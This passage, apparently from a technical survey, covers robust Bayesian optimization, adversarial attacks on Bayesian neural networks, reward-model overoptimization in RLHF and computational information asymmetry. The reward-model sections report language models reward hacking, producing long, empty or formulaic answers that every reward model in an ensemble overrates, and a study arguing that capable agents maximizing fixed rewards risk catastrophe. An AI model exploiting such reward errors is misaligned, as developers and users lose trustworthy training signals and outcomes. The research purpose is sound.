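Srinivas and colleagues also prove a version of the guarantee for functions that are not drawn at random. Each kernel has a norm that measures how rough a function is relative to that kernel. The second theorem covers every function whose norm is below a known limit, so the guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses such a function in advance. Neither theorem includes the other, because random draws from the process are too rough to have a finite norm.

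Protection against the worst function requires wider bands. With γ = 20 in round 1,000 and δ = 5%, the formula in the second theorem puts √β above 2,400. For the same values and a noise variance of 1, a later formula in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett, 2020) gives about 6.8 plus the limit on the norm. The regret bound is still weaker than the one for random functions. According to *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020), the bound for GP-UCB grows as √(γT) for random functions and as γ√T for functions of bounded norm, up to logarithmic factors. Once γ grows as fast as √T, the second bound no longer guarantees that average regret shrinks toward zero.

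Better algorithms recover √(γT), but some worst cases remain hard for any method. Lee and Javidi (2025), in *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization*, list matching upper and lower bounds for Matérn kernels, which show that worst-case regret grows as T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)). With ν = 5/2, cutting the average regret to a tenth takes about 250 times as many measurements in one dimension and a million times as many in ten dimensions.

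The main theorems also assume that the noise is normal with a known variance, and independent from one measurement to the next. The second theorem allows any noise of limited size, as long as it averages zero regardless of what has happened before. An instrument that consistently overrates one type of protein violates both noise assumptions.

Finally, the engineer must measure the same function that determines her regret. Each result is that function's value at the chosen option plus noise, so repeated measurements bring her estimate closer to the true value. This assumption is easy to overlook because the proofs include it in the definition of the problem.

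### A model that is slightly wrong everywhere

Suppose the true function isn't in the engineer's class, but some function in the class stays within ε of it at every option. The usual confidence bands are then no longer valid, as Bogunovic and Krause (2021) point out in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*. They widen the bands by an amount proportional to ε√t in round t, which adds a term of order εT√γ to the regret. They also give an algorithm that doesn't require ε as an input and has nearly the same guarantee.

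No algorithm can avoid regret of order εT in general. For example, suppose the engineer's class contains only flat functions, and one of a million options is worth 2ε while the rest are worth 0. The flat function with value ε is within ε of the truth everywhere, but it doesn't indicate which option is best. The engineer loses 2ε in every round until she happens to try that option, which takes about half a million attempts on average.

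*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) removes the extra factor of √γ. Its algorithm splits the space of options into smaller regions as measurements accumulate and fits a separate model in each, so errors in one region don't distort estimates elsewhere. After n rounds, the regret is at most of order √(γn) + nε, up to logarithmic factors. This bound requires a kernel that becomes simpler when restricted to a small region, as Matérn kernels do.

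Dividing the bound by n leaves an average regret of order ε, which does not shrink as n grows. With γ = 100, the earlier bound would leave 10ε. Either result is reassuring if ε is small, but ε has to cover the error on every option, so a few badly modelled options are enough to make it large.

Maran and Szepesvári also consider someone who must make a single choice using a fixed set of random measurements. Fitting a model to such data can magnify the misspecification. Their general bound multiplies ε by the square root of the kernel's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of independent features that the data can resolve. For some kernels with a regular structure, they reduce this factor to a logarithm or a power of a logarithm.

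### Learning the kernel from the data

The engineer rarely knows the right kernel, so she usually estimates settings such as the length scale, the distance at which two options' values become nearly unrelated. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, warn that wrong settings often make these algorithms settle on a poor local peak. Their method slowly adapts the settings to allow more complex functions, and its average regret provably goes to zero. Estimated settings may not converge to the right ones, but *Regret Bounds for Noise-Free Kernel-Based Bandits* (2020) finds that regret can still grow more slowly than the number of rounds if the algorithm explores enough.

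The search makes the estimation problem worse by concentrating measurements near the current best option. The model can then become overconfident where the next decision depends on it. Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, address this by raising the likelihood to a power α below 1. With normal noise, this is the same as increasing the noise variance from σ² to σ²/α.

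One regret bound covers a family of rules that includes expected improvement, which picks the option with the largest expected gain over the current best estimate. The bound holds even when the algorithm re-estimates the kernel's settings as it goes. Lowering α reduces the part of the bound that comes from noise, but it also makes the model slower to follow the data. The part that comes from the function's complexity eventually dominates, so the smallest α isn't the best.

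The theorem still requires the true function to have a bounded norm under every setting the algorithm might choose, so the engineer can be unsure which kernel in her family is best, but no kernel in it can be badly wrong. The theorem also covers only a fixed α. In practice, Li and Luo lower α when the model's predictions miss by more than its predicted uncertainty. For example, if the noise variance is 1 and the mean square of the model's own errors stays at 3 while its predicted uncertainty shrinks to zero, α settles at 0.5. They say a regret guarantee for this adaptive version is still an open problem.

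Li and Luo tested the adaptive version on 61 benchmark problems with four kinds of noise and three selection rules. It won more often than the ordinary posterior in nine of the twelve combinations and tied in one. With expected improvement and normal noise, it won on 39 problems and lost on 17. Results with heavy-tailed noise were mixed. They don't regard tempering as a substitute for a likelihood that allows for outliers.

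Earlier proofs for Thompson sampling with Gaussian processes enlarged the posterior variance without a Bayesian reason. *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors* (Roy, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) shows that this enlargement amounts to sampling from a tempered posterior. Its regret bound for Matérn kernels grows more slowly than T only if the number of dimensions is below 2ν.

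### Somebody alters the measurements

Now suppose an opponent can change the results the engineer sees. Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett let the opponent know the true function and limit the total size of the changes to a budget C. In their illustration, the opponent lowers the results near the highest peak by a third of the peak's height. GP-UCB soon stops measuring there and stays at a lower peak, even after the budget has run out. The early false results leave it with an estimate near the highest peak that is too low, and too little uncertainty about that estimate to measure there again, so its regret keeps growing in proportion to T.

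Their defence widens every band by an amount proportional to C, so that the altered results can't rule out the best option. This adds a term of order C√(γT) to the regret. They argue that any algorithm's regret must grow at least in proportion to C, because an opponent can cancel the best option's entire advantage each time the engineer tries it. Until the budget runs out, she can't distinguish that option from the others.

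*A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (Bogunovic, Li and colleagues, 2022) reduces the added term to order C × γ^(3/2). Its algorithm measures a small set of options many times each and averages the results, so the opponent has to change the results by much more in total to hide an option's value. With γ = 80 and a million rounds, the added term falls from about 8,900 × C to about 720 × C, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper also describes a weaker opponent who can't react to the option the engineer has just chosen. Other researchers have shown that the average regret can go to zero against this weaker opponent, even if the opponent alters every result by a limited amount.

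A budget C on the total size of the changes is no use against one enormous error, since a single result that is off by a million requires C to be at least a million. *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch, 2025) instead limits the number of altered results and allows the changes to be any size. Its model gives full weight to results within a set distance of an expected value, and less weight to results the farther they fall beyond that distance. If nobody alters any results, the regret bound matches that of GP-UCB.

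The average regret still goes to zero when up to about T^(1/4) of the T measurements are altered. That is roughly 10 in 10,000, or 32 in a million, so the tolerated share shrinks as the search goes on. A median, by contrast, can withstand a fixed share of bad data. In experiments, Ezzerg and colleagues found that their method also worked with about T^(1/3) altered results. This version fixes the expected value in advance, because an opponent could manipulate one that the algorithm learned from the data. A second version learns it more cautiously, but its guarantee allows only about T^(1/7) altered results.

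### When only a proxy can be measured

Suppose the engineer wants a protein that works in patients but can measure only how it performs in a laboratory test. She is then measuring a proxy P for her true objective V. Even if her model of P is perfect, the guarantee applies only to P.

Let x* be the best protein for patients and x the one she chooses. Her true loss is

V(x*) − V(x) = [P(x*) − P(x)] + [V(x*) − P(x*)] + [P(x) − V(x)].

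The first bracket is at most her regret on the proxy, which Bayesian optimization can drive towards zero on average. The second is how much the test underrates the best protein, and the third is how much it overrates the chosen one. If Δ is the largest gap between the proxy and the true objective over all the options, the last two brackets add up to at most 2Δ. Bogunovic and Krause use the same calculation to compare regret on a function with regret on its approximation. More measurements reduce only the first bracket, so the guarantee limits the rest of the loss only through Δ.

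That gap can be large even if the test is accurate for most proteins. Suppose it is accurate to within 0.1 for every protein except one small family, whose members score 15 but are worthless in patients. The best of the other proteins is worth 10. A successful search settles on the worthless family, so its regret on the proxy goes to zero while its true loss is 10 per round. A less thorough search might have stopped at the protein worth 10.

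Measuring every choice protected the engineer from errors in her model, because a protein that the model overrated would score lower than predicted in the test. This doesn't help when the test itself overrates a protein, because repeating the test only narrows the band around 15, which is the correct value of the proxy. Li and Luo's adaptive tempering wouldn't detect the problem either, because the model's predictions agree with the measurements. The methods for altered results can't fix it, because the difference between P and V is present in every measurement, so the budget of alterations grows with T.

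She can do better if she can measure the true objective at least sometimes. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2022) study searches that combine an objective that takes many resources to measure with approximations that take fewer. They find that poor approximations can make a search use more resources than it would without them. Their method limits, with a probability the user can control, how much worse an unreliable source can make the search than ordinary Bayesian optimization. This guarantee doesn't help someone who has only the proxy, because ordinary Bayesian optimization measures the objective itself.

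## Do uncertainty estimates stop learned models from being exploited?

The protein engineer's Gaussian process gave her a measure of uncertainty for every protein, but an ordinary neural network gives an answer without one. Researchers have tried to add such a measure, hoping that hostile inputs and undeserved high scores would then come with high uncertainty. They have tested this on image classifiers under attack and on reward models for training language models.

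### Neural networks with a posterior

A neural network computes its output using many adjustable weights, and ordinary training finds one value for each. A Bayesian neural network instead starts with a prior over the weights and averages its predictions over the posterior. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate approximation, draws samples from the posterior but is too slow for large networks. Variational inference is faster and fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

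An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Most attacks use the gradient, which measures how the network's error changes with each pixel. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and usually causes more errors.

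Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues argued in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) that Bayesian averaging removes the slope these attacks follow. Real images occupy a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values. With unlimited data and infinitely many weights, every network in the posterior fits perfectly on that surface, so the error has no slope along it. The data don't determine the slope in directions off the surface. For each network whose error rises in one of those directions, another fits the data equally well and has the opposite slope. A uniform prior gives both networks the same weight, so their slopes cancel in the average.

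In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) made this argument more rigorous by using the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process. Their proof assumes that the surface is flat. They also reported that Bayesian networks resisted attacks that don't use gradients.

Inputs near a point of zero slope can still be unsafe. Suppose the score that two equally weighted networks give the correct label changes by 3d − 50d² in one and −3d − 50d² in the other at a distance d from the surface. Their slopes cancel at d = 0, but the average score has fallen by 4.5 at d = 0.3.

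Carbone and colleagues tested their theory on 500 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. A network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still classified 96% correctly after the one-step attack and 97% after the many-step attack. Changing each pixel by the same amount in a random direction reduced accuracy to 85%. They took these results as support for the theorem, but they should also have suspected the attacks. A search for harmful changes should reduce accuracy at least as much as random changes do. These attacks reduced it less, so their search failed, and a better one may succeed.

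### The re-evaluation

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code behind this and several similar claims and found errors in the attacks. Carbone and colleagues had averaged the gradients of individual networks, when they should have used the gradient of the average prediction's error. The code also twice applied softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Very large scores caused numerical overflow, which set many gradients to zero.

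After Feng and colleagues fixed these problems, a 40-step attack reduced the accuracy of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network to 2.2% and that of the variational network to 0.07%. The researchers don't dispute the theorem about the infinite limit, but they found no sign that it protects real networks.

They then trained their own networks on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The table compares Bayesian networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with ordinary networks of the same design.

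| Images and network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy after a 40-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, Bayesian | 99.3% | 0.6% |
| Digits, ordinary | 99.3% | 1.1% |
| Clothing, Bayesian | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Clothing, ordinary | 92.3% | 8.0% |

Three approximations faster than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and an ordinary network all fell to about 5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Random guessing would get 10%. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was feasible only for a network of about 100,000 weights, so the robustness of larger networks trained that way is still unknown.

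In a linear model, an attack can change the score a lot while leaving a Bayesian almost as certain of it. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, and each pixel's coefficient has a posterior mean of 0.1 or −0.1 and an independent posterior standard deviation of 0.01. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.1 in whichever direction raises the expected score. The expected score rises by 784 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.8, but the standard deviation of that rise is only 0.1 × 0.01 × √784 = 0.03. The rise is large because the attacker makes all the small effects add up, and its standard deviation is small because the independent errors in the coefficients mostly cancel.

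### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

Even when a network's answers are wrong, its uncertainty might still reveal the attack. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain, and measured accuracy on the rest, averaging over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50%, and one that always rejected clean images first would score 12.5%.

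Feng and colleagues' strongest attack takes 40 steps to make the network's answer wrong and another 40 to make the network confident. On CIFAR-10, the three Bayesian methods scored about 20%, which is worse than chance. Attacks aimed only at accuracy did almost as much damage, because the networks tended to be more confident about attacked images than about clean ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better, scoring 60% on digits and 41% on clothing. Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing, but the score on digits is somewhat better than chance. An earlier claim that this kind of detection worked on photographs of cats and dogs no longer held once they corrected the code.

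*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) extended these attacks beyond image classifiers. The method needs only samples from a model's predictions. It can push the average prediction towards a chosen target or reshape the whole predictive distribution, including its spread.

In one example, a winery reports 11 chemical measurements to a rating agency, which uses a small Bayesian neural network to predict quality. The true measurements give the wine an expected value of 1.4. The winery raises this to its target of 3 by altering the measurements slightly (a total change of length 0.5). A somewhat larger change raises the predicted probability that the wine's quality exceeds 7.5 from almost zero to above 0.9. The attack worked almost as well when the winery knew the agency's training data but not the design of its network.

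This attack can work even if the agency's beliefs about wine are correct. A wine that really had the reported measurements might well be excellent. The agency's mistake, like the buyer's with the hand-picked machine parts, was to treat the reported numbers as though nobody had chosen them to impress it.

Arce and colleagues also trained a variational network on handwritten digits and then showed it images of letters. Its uncertainty was normally higher for the letters. Small changes to the digits made the network so unsure about them that its uncertainty was nearly useless for telling digits from letters. Changing the letters to make the network confident about them was harder, but stronger changes also nearly removed the difference in uncertainty.

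Some kinds of uncertainty are hard to manipulate. In a linear regression with 1,000 observations, Arce and colleagues expected attacks on the predictive spread to fail because nearly all of the spread came from noise that was the same for every input. With only ten observations, an attacker could increase the spread by moving inputs away from the training data.

### Reward models under optimization

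A reward model is a neural network too, and training a language model against it amounts to a search for its errors. Developers usually show people pairs of answers and fit the reward model to their choices, assuming that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the model's scores.

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens when a language model optimizes such scores too hard. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so they could measure true quality without collecting human ratings. As the language model diverged from its starting point, the gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, then fell.

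Such declines sometimes occur outside language models too. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) generated small artificial environments with pairs of true and proxy rewards, then optimized the proxies with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. They used their theory to derive two remedies, stopping optimization early and maximizing the worst-case reward when the true reward is uncertain.

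For language models, a popular remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models and compare their scores. In 2023, Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested three ways of combining the scores: using the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. They found that ensembles reduced overoptimization, but they used synthetic preference labels.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a more cautious conclusion. For each of three tasks and each model size, they took five pretrained networks that differed only in random seed and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models. At the largest size, the models for one summarization task had similar accuracy, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretrained networks each picked the best of 16 answers,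 they chose different ones more than half the time.

Ensembles of five reward models did better than single models, and ensembles whose members were built from different pretrained networks did better than ensembles whose members shared one. But neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic layouts. In one case, every reward model in the ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question.

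### Why an ensemble misses a shared error

Suppose the score that member i gives an answer is

rᵢ = V + B + eᵢ,

where V is the answer's true value, B is an error that all members share, and eᵢ is an error of that member alone. The average score is V + B plus the average of the individual errors. The disagreement between members depends only on the eᵢ, because V and B are the same for all of them. If every member learned from the same data that long answers are good, they will all overrate a long, empty answer without disagreeing about it.

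Adding members can make this harder to notice. Suppose B and eᵢ each have a variance of 0.5 across answers. Someone who estimated the average score's error variance from the members' disagreement would get 0.1 for five members and 0.005 for 100. The correct figures are 0.6 and 0.505. The extra 95 members would make her much more confident but the average only slightly more accurate.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for language models trained on the average reward from several reward models. If the reward models are unbiased, adding more of them brings the trained model closer to the one that the true reward would produce. If they share a bias, the trained model approaches the best model for the biased reward.

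An exact posterior wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. If every reward function with substantial posterior probability values length too highly, that error won't show up as uncertainty in the posterior either. Eisenstein and colleagues make a related criticism of methods that calculate a set of plausible rewards mathematically. These methods account for the limited number of human comparisons, but not for what pretraining left out of the network's representation of the answers.

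### Should uncertainty raise or lower a score?

Developers who have an estimate of uncertainty must still decide how to use it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, work out two answers for training with a divergence penalty. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The developers maximize

average reward − β × divergence from the original model,

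where β sets the strength of the penalty. When the reward r of each answer is known, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose r is uncertain, with mean μ and variance σ² for a given answer. A Bayesian who maximizes the expected value of this objective replaces r with μ. The variance has no effect because the objective is linear in the reward.

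Hahami and colleagues' Bayesian treatment uses a different construction, known as control as inference. It introduces an imaginary event, "success", which has probability exp(r/β) after shifting the rewards so that the highest is zero. It then applies Bayes' rule to find how likely each answer is, given that success occurred. Averaging over the uncertain reward gives an effective reward of

β × log E[exp(r/β)], which equals μ + σ²/(2β) if r is normally distributed.

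This rule favours uncertain answers. Suppose β = 1, and answer A has a certain reward of −2, while answer B has a reward of 0 or −4 with equal probability, so both average −2. The probability of success is e⁻² = 0.14 for A and (1 + e⁻⁴)/2 = 0.51 for B. B is therefore nearly four times as likely to succeed, and its effective reward is −0.67.

The plus sign comes from the exponential likelihood, not from Bayes' rule itself. If the probability of success were 1 + r/4, it would be 0.5 for both answers, and Bayes' rule would treat them alike. When the likelihood is linear in the reward, only the mean reward matters. The exponential likelihood gives a chance of a very good outcome more weight than an equal chance of a very bad one.

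The second treatment imagines an opponent who can replace the developers' beliefs about the reward with worse ones, but pays β times the divergence between the two. For a normal distribution, the opponent's best move is to lower the mean by σ²/β, which costs σ²/(2β). The effective reward is therefore

μ − σ²/β + σ²/(2β) = μ − σ²/(2β).

The next table applies all three rules to three hypothetical answers with β = 1. The reward models score the first answer accurately, but their scores for the second differ from one another. The third exploits an error they all share, and its true value is 0.

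| Answer | Mean score | Standard deviation | Control as inference | Expected reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.13 | 2.00 | 1.88 |
| Unfamiliar | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.63 | 2.50 | 1.38 |
| Shared error | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.05 | 3.00 | 2.96 |

Control as inference ranks the unfamiliar answer first. The worst-case rule ranks that answer last, but it ranks the worthless third answer first, because that answer's small standard deviation results in only a small penalty.

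Adding a bonus for uncertainty is sometimes reasonable. The engineer's upper confidence bound rule did this, and because she measured each protein she chose, an overrated protein's score soon fell. Developers who train a language model against a fixed reward model get no such correction during training.

Hahami and colleagues show that the worst-case formula includes all three rules that Coste and colleagues tested. The effective reward approaches the ensemble's average as β becomes very large, and its lowest score as β approaches zero. For a normal distribution, subtracting 1/(2β) times the variance from the average matches the formula exactly. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty on divergence and the penalty on the imaginary opponent are different and need not share the same β.

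The variance formula can be very inaccurate if the scores aren't normally distributed. Suppose eight members of an ensemble score an answer 3 and two score it −1, giving a mean of 2.2 and a variance of 2.56. With β = 0.25, the exact worst-case reward is about −0.6, but the variance formula gives −2.9, far below any member's score. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few members. With five, the relative error is about 71%. Hahami and colleagues, who ran no experiments, still recommend the variance formula as a default because the rest of the distribution is even harder to estimate from a small ensemble.

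### Tracking uncertainty and adding pessimism

Tracking uncertainty can help even without pessimism. The plain average of an ensemble cancels part of the members' individual errors. In the million-option search, the reasoner who knew which scores were noisy avoided the bad options just by maximizing expected value.

A penalty for uncertainty can rank an uncertain answer below a familiar one even when the uncertain answer has a higher expected value. This can protect developers whose estimates are too high for unfamiliar answers, but it also rejects some answers that are both new and good. If every answer is equally uncertain, the penalty lowers all the scores by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. More pessimism isn't necessarily better. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the lowest score did worse overall than the other rules they tested, including the plain average.

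Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tested a method that gives less weight to rewards when an ensemble disagrees about an action's value or when annotators disagree about its reward. The tests used small grid worlds and simulated walking robots, with three simulated annotators. Compared with nine other methods, it reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. One of the nine also used an ensemble but didn't discount rewards, so the comparison suggests that the discount itself helped.

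The theory behind the method assumes that the expected error in the reward is never larger than some increasing function of the two kinds of disagreement, so the error must be small when disagreement is low. That assumption rules out large shared errors, which Eisenstein and colleagues found ensembles couldn't fix.

### How much optimization can the data support?

Developers can also limit how far the language model moves from its starting point, whatever the reward model's uncertainty. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how large this divergence budget should be, given the amount of preference data. In their model, each possible answer has an independent true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. The developers have M comparisons between pairs of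 answers and allow an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most K from the starting model. The average gain in true reward over the starting model then satisfies

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where "log" is the natural logarithm and "min" means the smaller of the two quantities.

Without information about the rewards, the starting model earns the average reward. A standard inequality relating averages to divergence shows that a policy within the budget gains at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Minimizing this bound over t gives σ√(2K).

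The other limit is the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing an uncompared answer gains nothing on average. The developers therefore can't do better than picking the best relevant answer among those compared. The highest of about 2pM normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average.

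If σ = 1, p = 0.001 and M = 300,000, the data limit the gain to 3.6, and a divergence budget above 6.4 can't raise that limit. Best-of-N sampling reaches a divergence of 6.4 at about N = 1,600. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to 4.2.

The bound applies to every method of using the comparisons, including exact Bayesian inference. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a method with the right comparisons can come within a constant factor of the bound. Their method scores each answer by its posterior mean reward, so an answer's expected true reward equals its expected score. With this proxy, increasing the budget may stop helping but can't reduce the expected true reward. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured therefore shows that their reward models were not correct posterior means.

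To test the predicted effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. It compared pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and they trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each trained model for best-of-N sampling on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average reward according to the judge.

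The theory predicts that this peak grows linearly with √(log M). For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks and log M explained 99.0%, so the data can't really distinguish between them. √M and M fit worse, at 80.3% and 57.1%. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the two larger models. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the fits weakened slightly, and log M fit marginally better than √(log M) for the smallest model.

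The experimenters could see the judge's scores and pick the best N afterwards. Developers who have only the reward model can't see which N is best, so they may optimize too little or too much. The experiment also treats the judge's score as the true objective, so it can't show where the judge is wrong about what people want.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study what can happen without such a limit, when an agent knows its environment and perfectly maximizes a fixed reward for outcomes. For example, a humanoid robot that acts at random will probably fall over and do little harm, whereas a superintelligent one that maximizes an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world in ways its designer would hate. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two robots.

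Marklund and colleagues measure a proxy's quality by how many bits of information it carries about the true reward. A proxy built from a message of fixed length can't carry more information than the message contains. They prove that under certain conditions, almost any fixed reward for outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, and that specifying a reward that avoids this would take an impractically large number of bits. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results.

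In their model, the proxy is fixed in the sense that it can depend on the true reward but can't change with what the agent learns about its environment. An average over candidate rewards, with or without an uncertainty penalty, still counts as fixed if it depends only on the designer's message. The model doesn't cover an agent that keeps revising its beliefs about the objective as it learns about the world. Whether such an agent would be safer depends on whether it could still learn that those beliefs were wrong.

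## What happens when the optimizer can compute more than the evaluator?

An evaluator can have a correct prior, a correct likelihood and honest data, and still be misled because she can't work out what they imply. The rules of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1 and make B at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. To obey these rules fully, a reasoner would have to know every consequence of her beliefs, however long the calculation, and no real reasoner does.

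Suppose a stranger shows a bettor the number 39,888,977, tells her truthfully that it is the product of two primes, and offers to bet on the last digit of the smaller one. An ideal Bayesian would be certain that the digit is 3, because the number is 5683 × 7019. The bettor has no time to factor it. She knows that large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so she sensibly gives each digit a 25% chance. But the stranger made the number by multiplying the two primes, so he knows the digit and can win every bet. He doesn't need a faster computer than hers, because multiplying is easier than factoring.

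*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2011) describes a hypothetical contract that contains a 10,000-digit number and pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of that number's factors. The seller could estimate the contract's value fairly well, but no investment bank could.

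### Hiding bad assets in public view

Nobody sells such contracts, but Arora, Barak and colleagues show that a seller can get the same advantage with ordinary mortgage products. In their model, a bank holds many classes of mortgages, grouped by features such as location and credit score. Each mortgage defaults with probability one half in a good class and with certainty in a "lemon" class. The bank knows which classes are lemons, but the buyer has only a correct prior over how many there are.

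The bank bundles the mortgages into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). Each CDO combines mortgages from different classes and pays a fixed amount unless defaults exceed a threshold. The bank publishes the contents of every CDO.

Suppose there are 1,000 products of 10,000 mortgages each. Without lemons, a product has about 5,000 defaults, with a standard deviation of 50. If each product pays out unless more than 5,150 of its mortgages default, only about 1.3 of the 1,000 products fail on average. Now suppose 20,000 of the ten million mortgages are lemons. If the bank assigns mortgages at random, each product gets about 20 lemons, and the average number of failures rises to only 2.5. But if the bank puts 300 lemons into each of 66 products, about half of those fail, and the total rises to about 34. Lemons make up just 3% of a rigged product, but defaults in a large pool vary so little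 that this small shift can take them past the threshold.

If each class contains many mortgages, rigging makes the lemon classes appear together in the same products more often than they would by chance. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible set of lemon classes for this pattern. If she didn't find it, she could safely buy, and a random assignment would almost always pass this check. But even with 1,000 classes and 20 lemon classes among them, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets to check.

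Faster methods can find a crude pattern, but Arora, Barak and colleagues assume that none can find a subtle one. In a network that links each class to every product containing its mortgages, the rigged products and lemon classes form a part with slightly too many links. The planted dense subgraph assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell such a network from a random one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Cryptographers have proposed basing an encryption system on the same assumption.

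Suppose the number of lemon classes ranges from 0 to 2n, with an average of n. Random assignment then reduces the portfolio's expected yield by an amount negligible compared with n. Under the hardness assumption, undetectable rigging can reduce it by more than n^1.1. Ignoring constants, that exceeds 2n once n is above 1,024. Buyers can therefore lose more than the lemons would have been worth as good assets, because a product that crosses its threshold pays nothing for its good mortgages either.

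If a buyer who understands the bank's incentives assumes that every portfolio is rigged, she will offer too little for an honest one. An honest bank has no known simple way to prove its portfolio is clean. In some versions of the model, the buyer can't prove tampering even after the products fail. Arora, Barak and colleagues say that tamperproof designs exist for their simple setting. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (2010) studies products whose prescribed structure limits the damage a seller can do by choosing where to put the lemons.

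The hardness assumption is unproven. Some of the evidence for assumptions like it comes from the low-degree method, which tests whether fairly simple statistics can detect a hidden pattern. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) uses this method to predict that finding dense subgraphs of certain sizes and densities takes a long time. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) has since disproved a general conjecture behind the method by constructing patterns that these statistics miss but a fast test detects, even after random noise has altered the network. This doesn't give buyers a way to find the lemons, but it weakens the case that no way exists.

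### Too many questions about one dataset

A search can also mislead an evaluator through the questions she answers. Suppose a health agency has the records of 1,000 people chosen at random. It uses them to answer questions about what fraction of the population has some property, and wants every answer to be within 10 percentage points of the truth. If the questions are fixed in advance, the agency can report the fraction in its sample. Even with ten million questions, there is at least a 95% chance that all the answers are accurate enough.

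This changes if each question can depend on earlier answers. Suppose an analyst asks about 1,001 traits, each present in half the population and unrelated to a certain disease. For each trait, she asks how often its presence or absence matches that of the disease. The true figure is always 50%, but the sample figures differ from it by about 1.3 points on average. She then asks how accurately a majority vote of the traits predicts the disease, with a trait's presence counting for the disease if the two matched more than half the time in the sample, and against it otherwise. The vote is right for about 79% of the people in the sample but only 50% of the population, so the agency's answer to her 1,002nd question is off by about 29 points.

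Better methods, such as adding carefully chosen noise to the answers, allow an efficient agency with n records to answer about n² adaptive questions, or about a million for 1,000 records, ignoring constants. Hardt and Ullman prove in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014) that no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n³ such questions. Their proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Steinke and Ullman's *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) lowers the limit to about n², which is close to what the better methods achieve.

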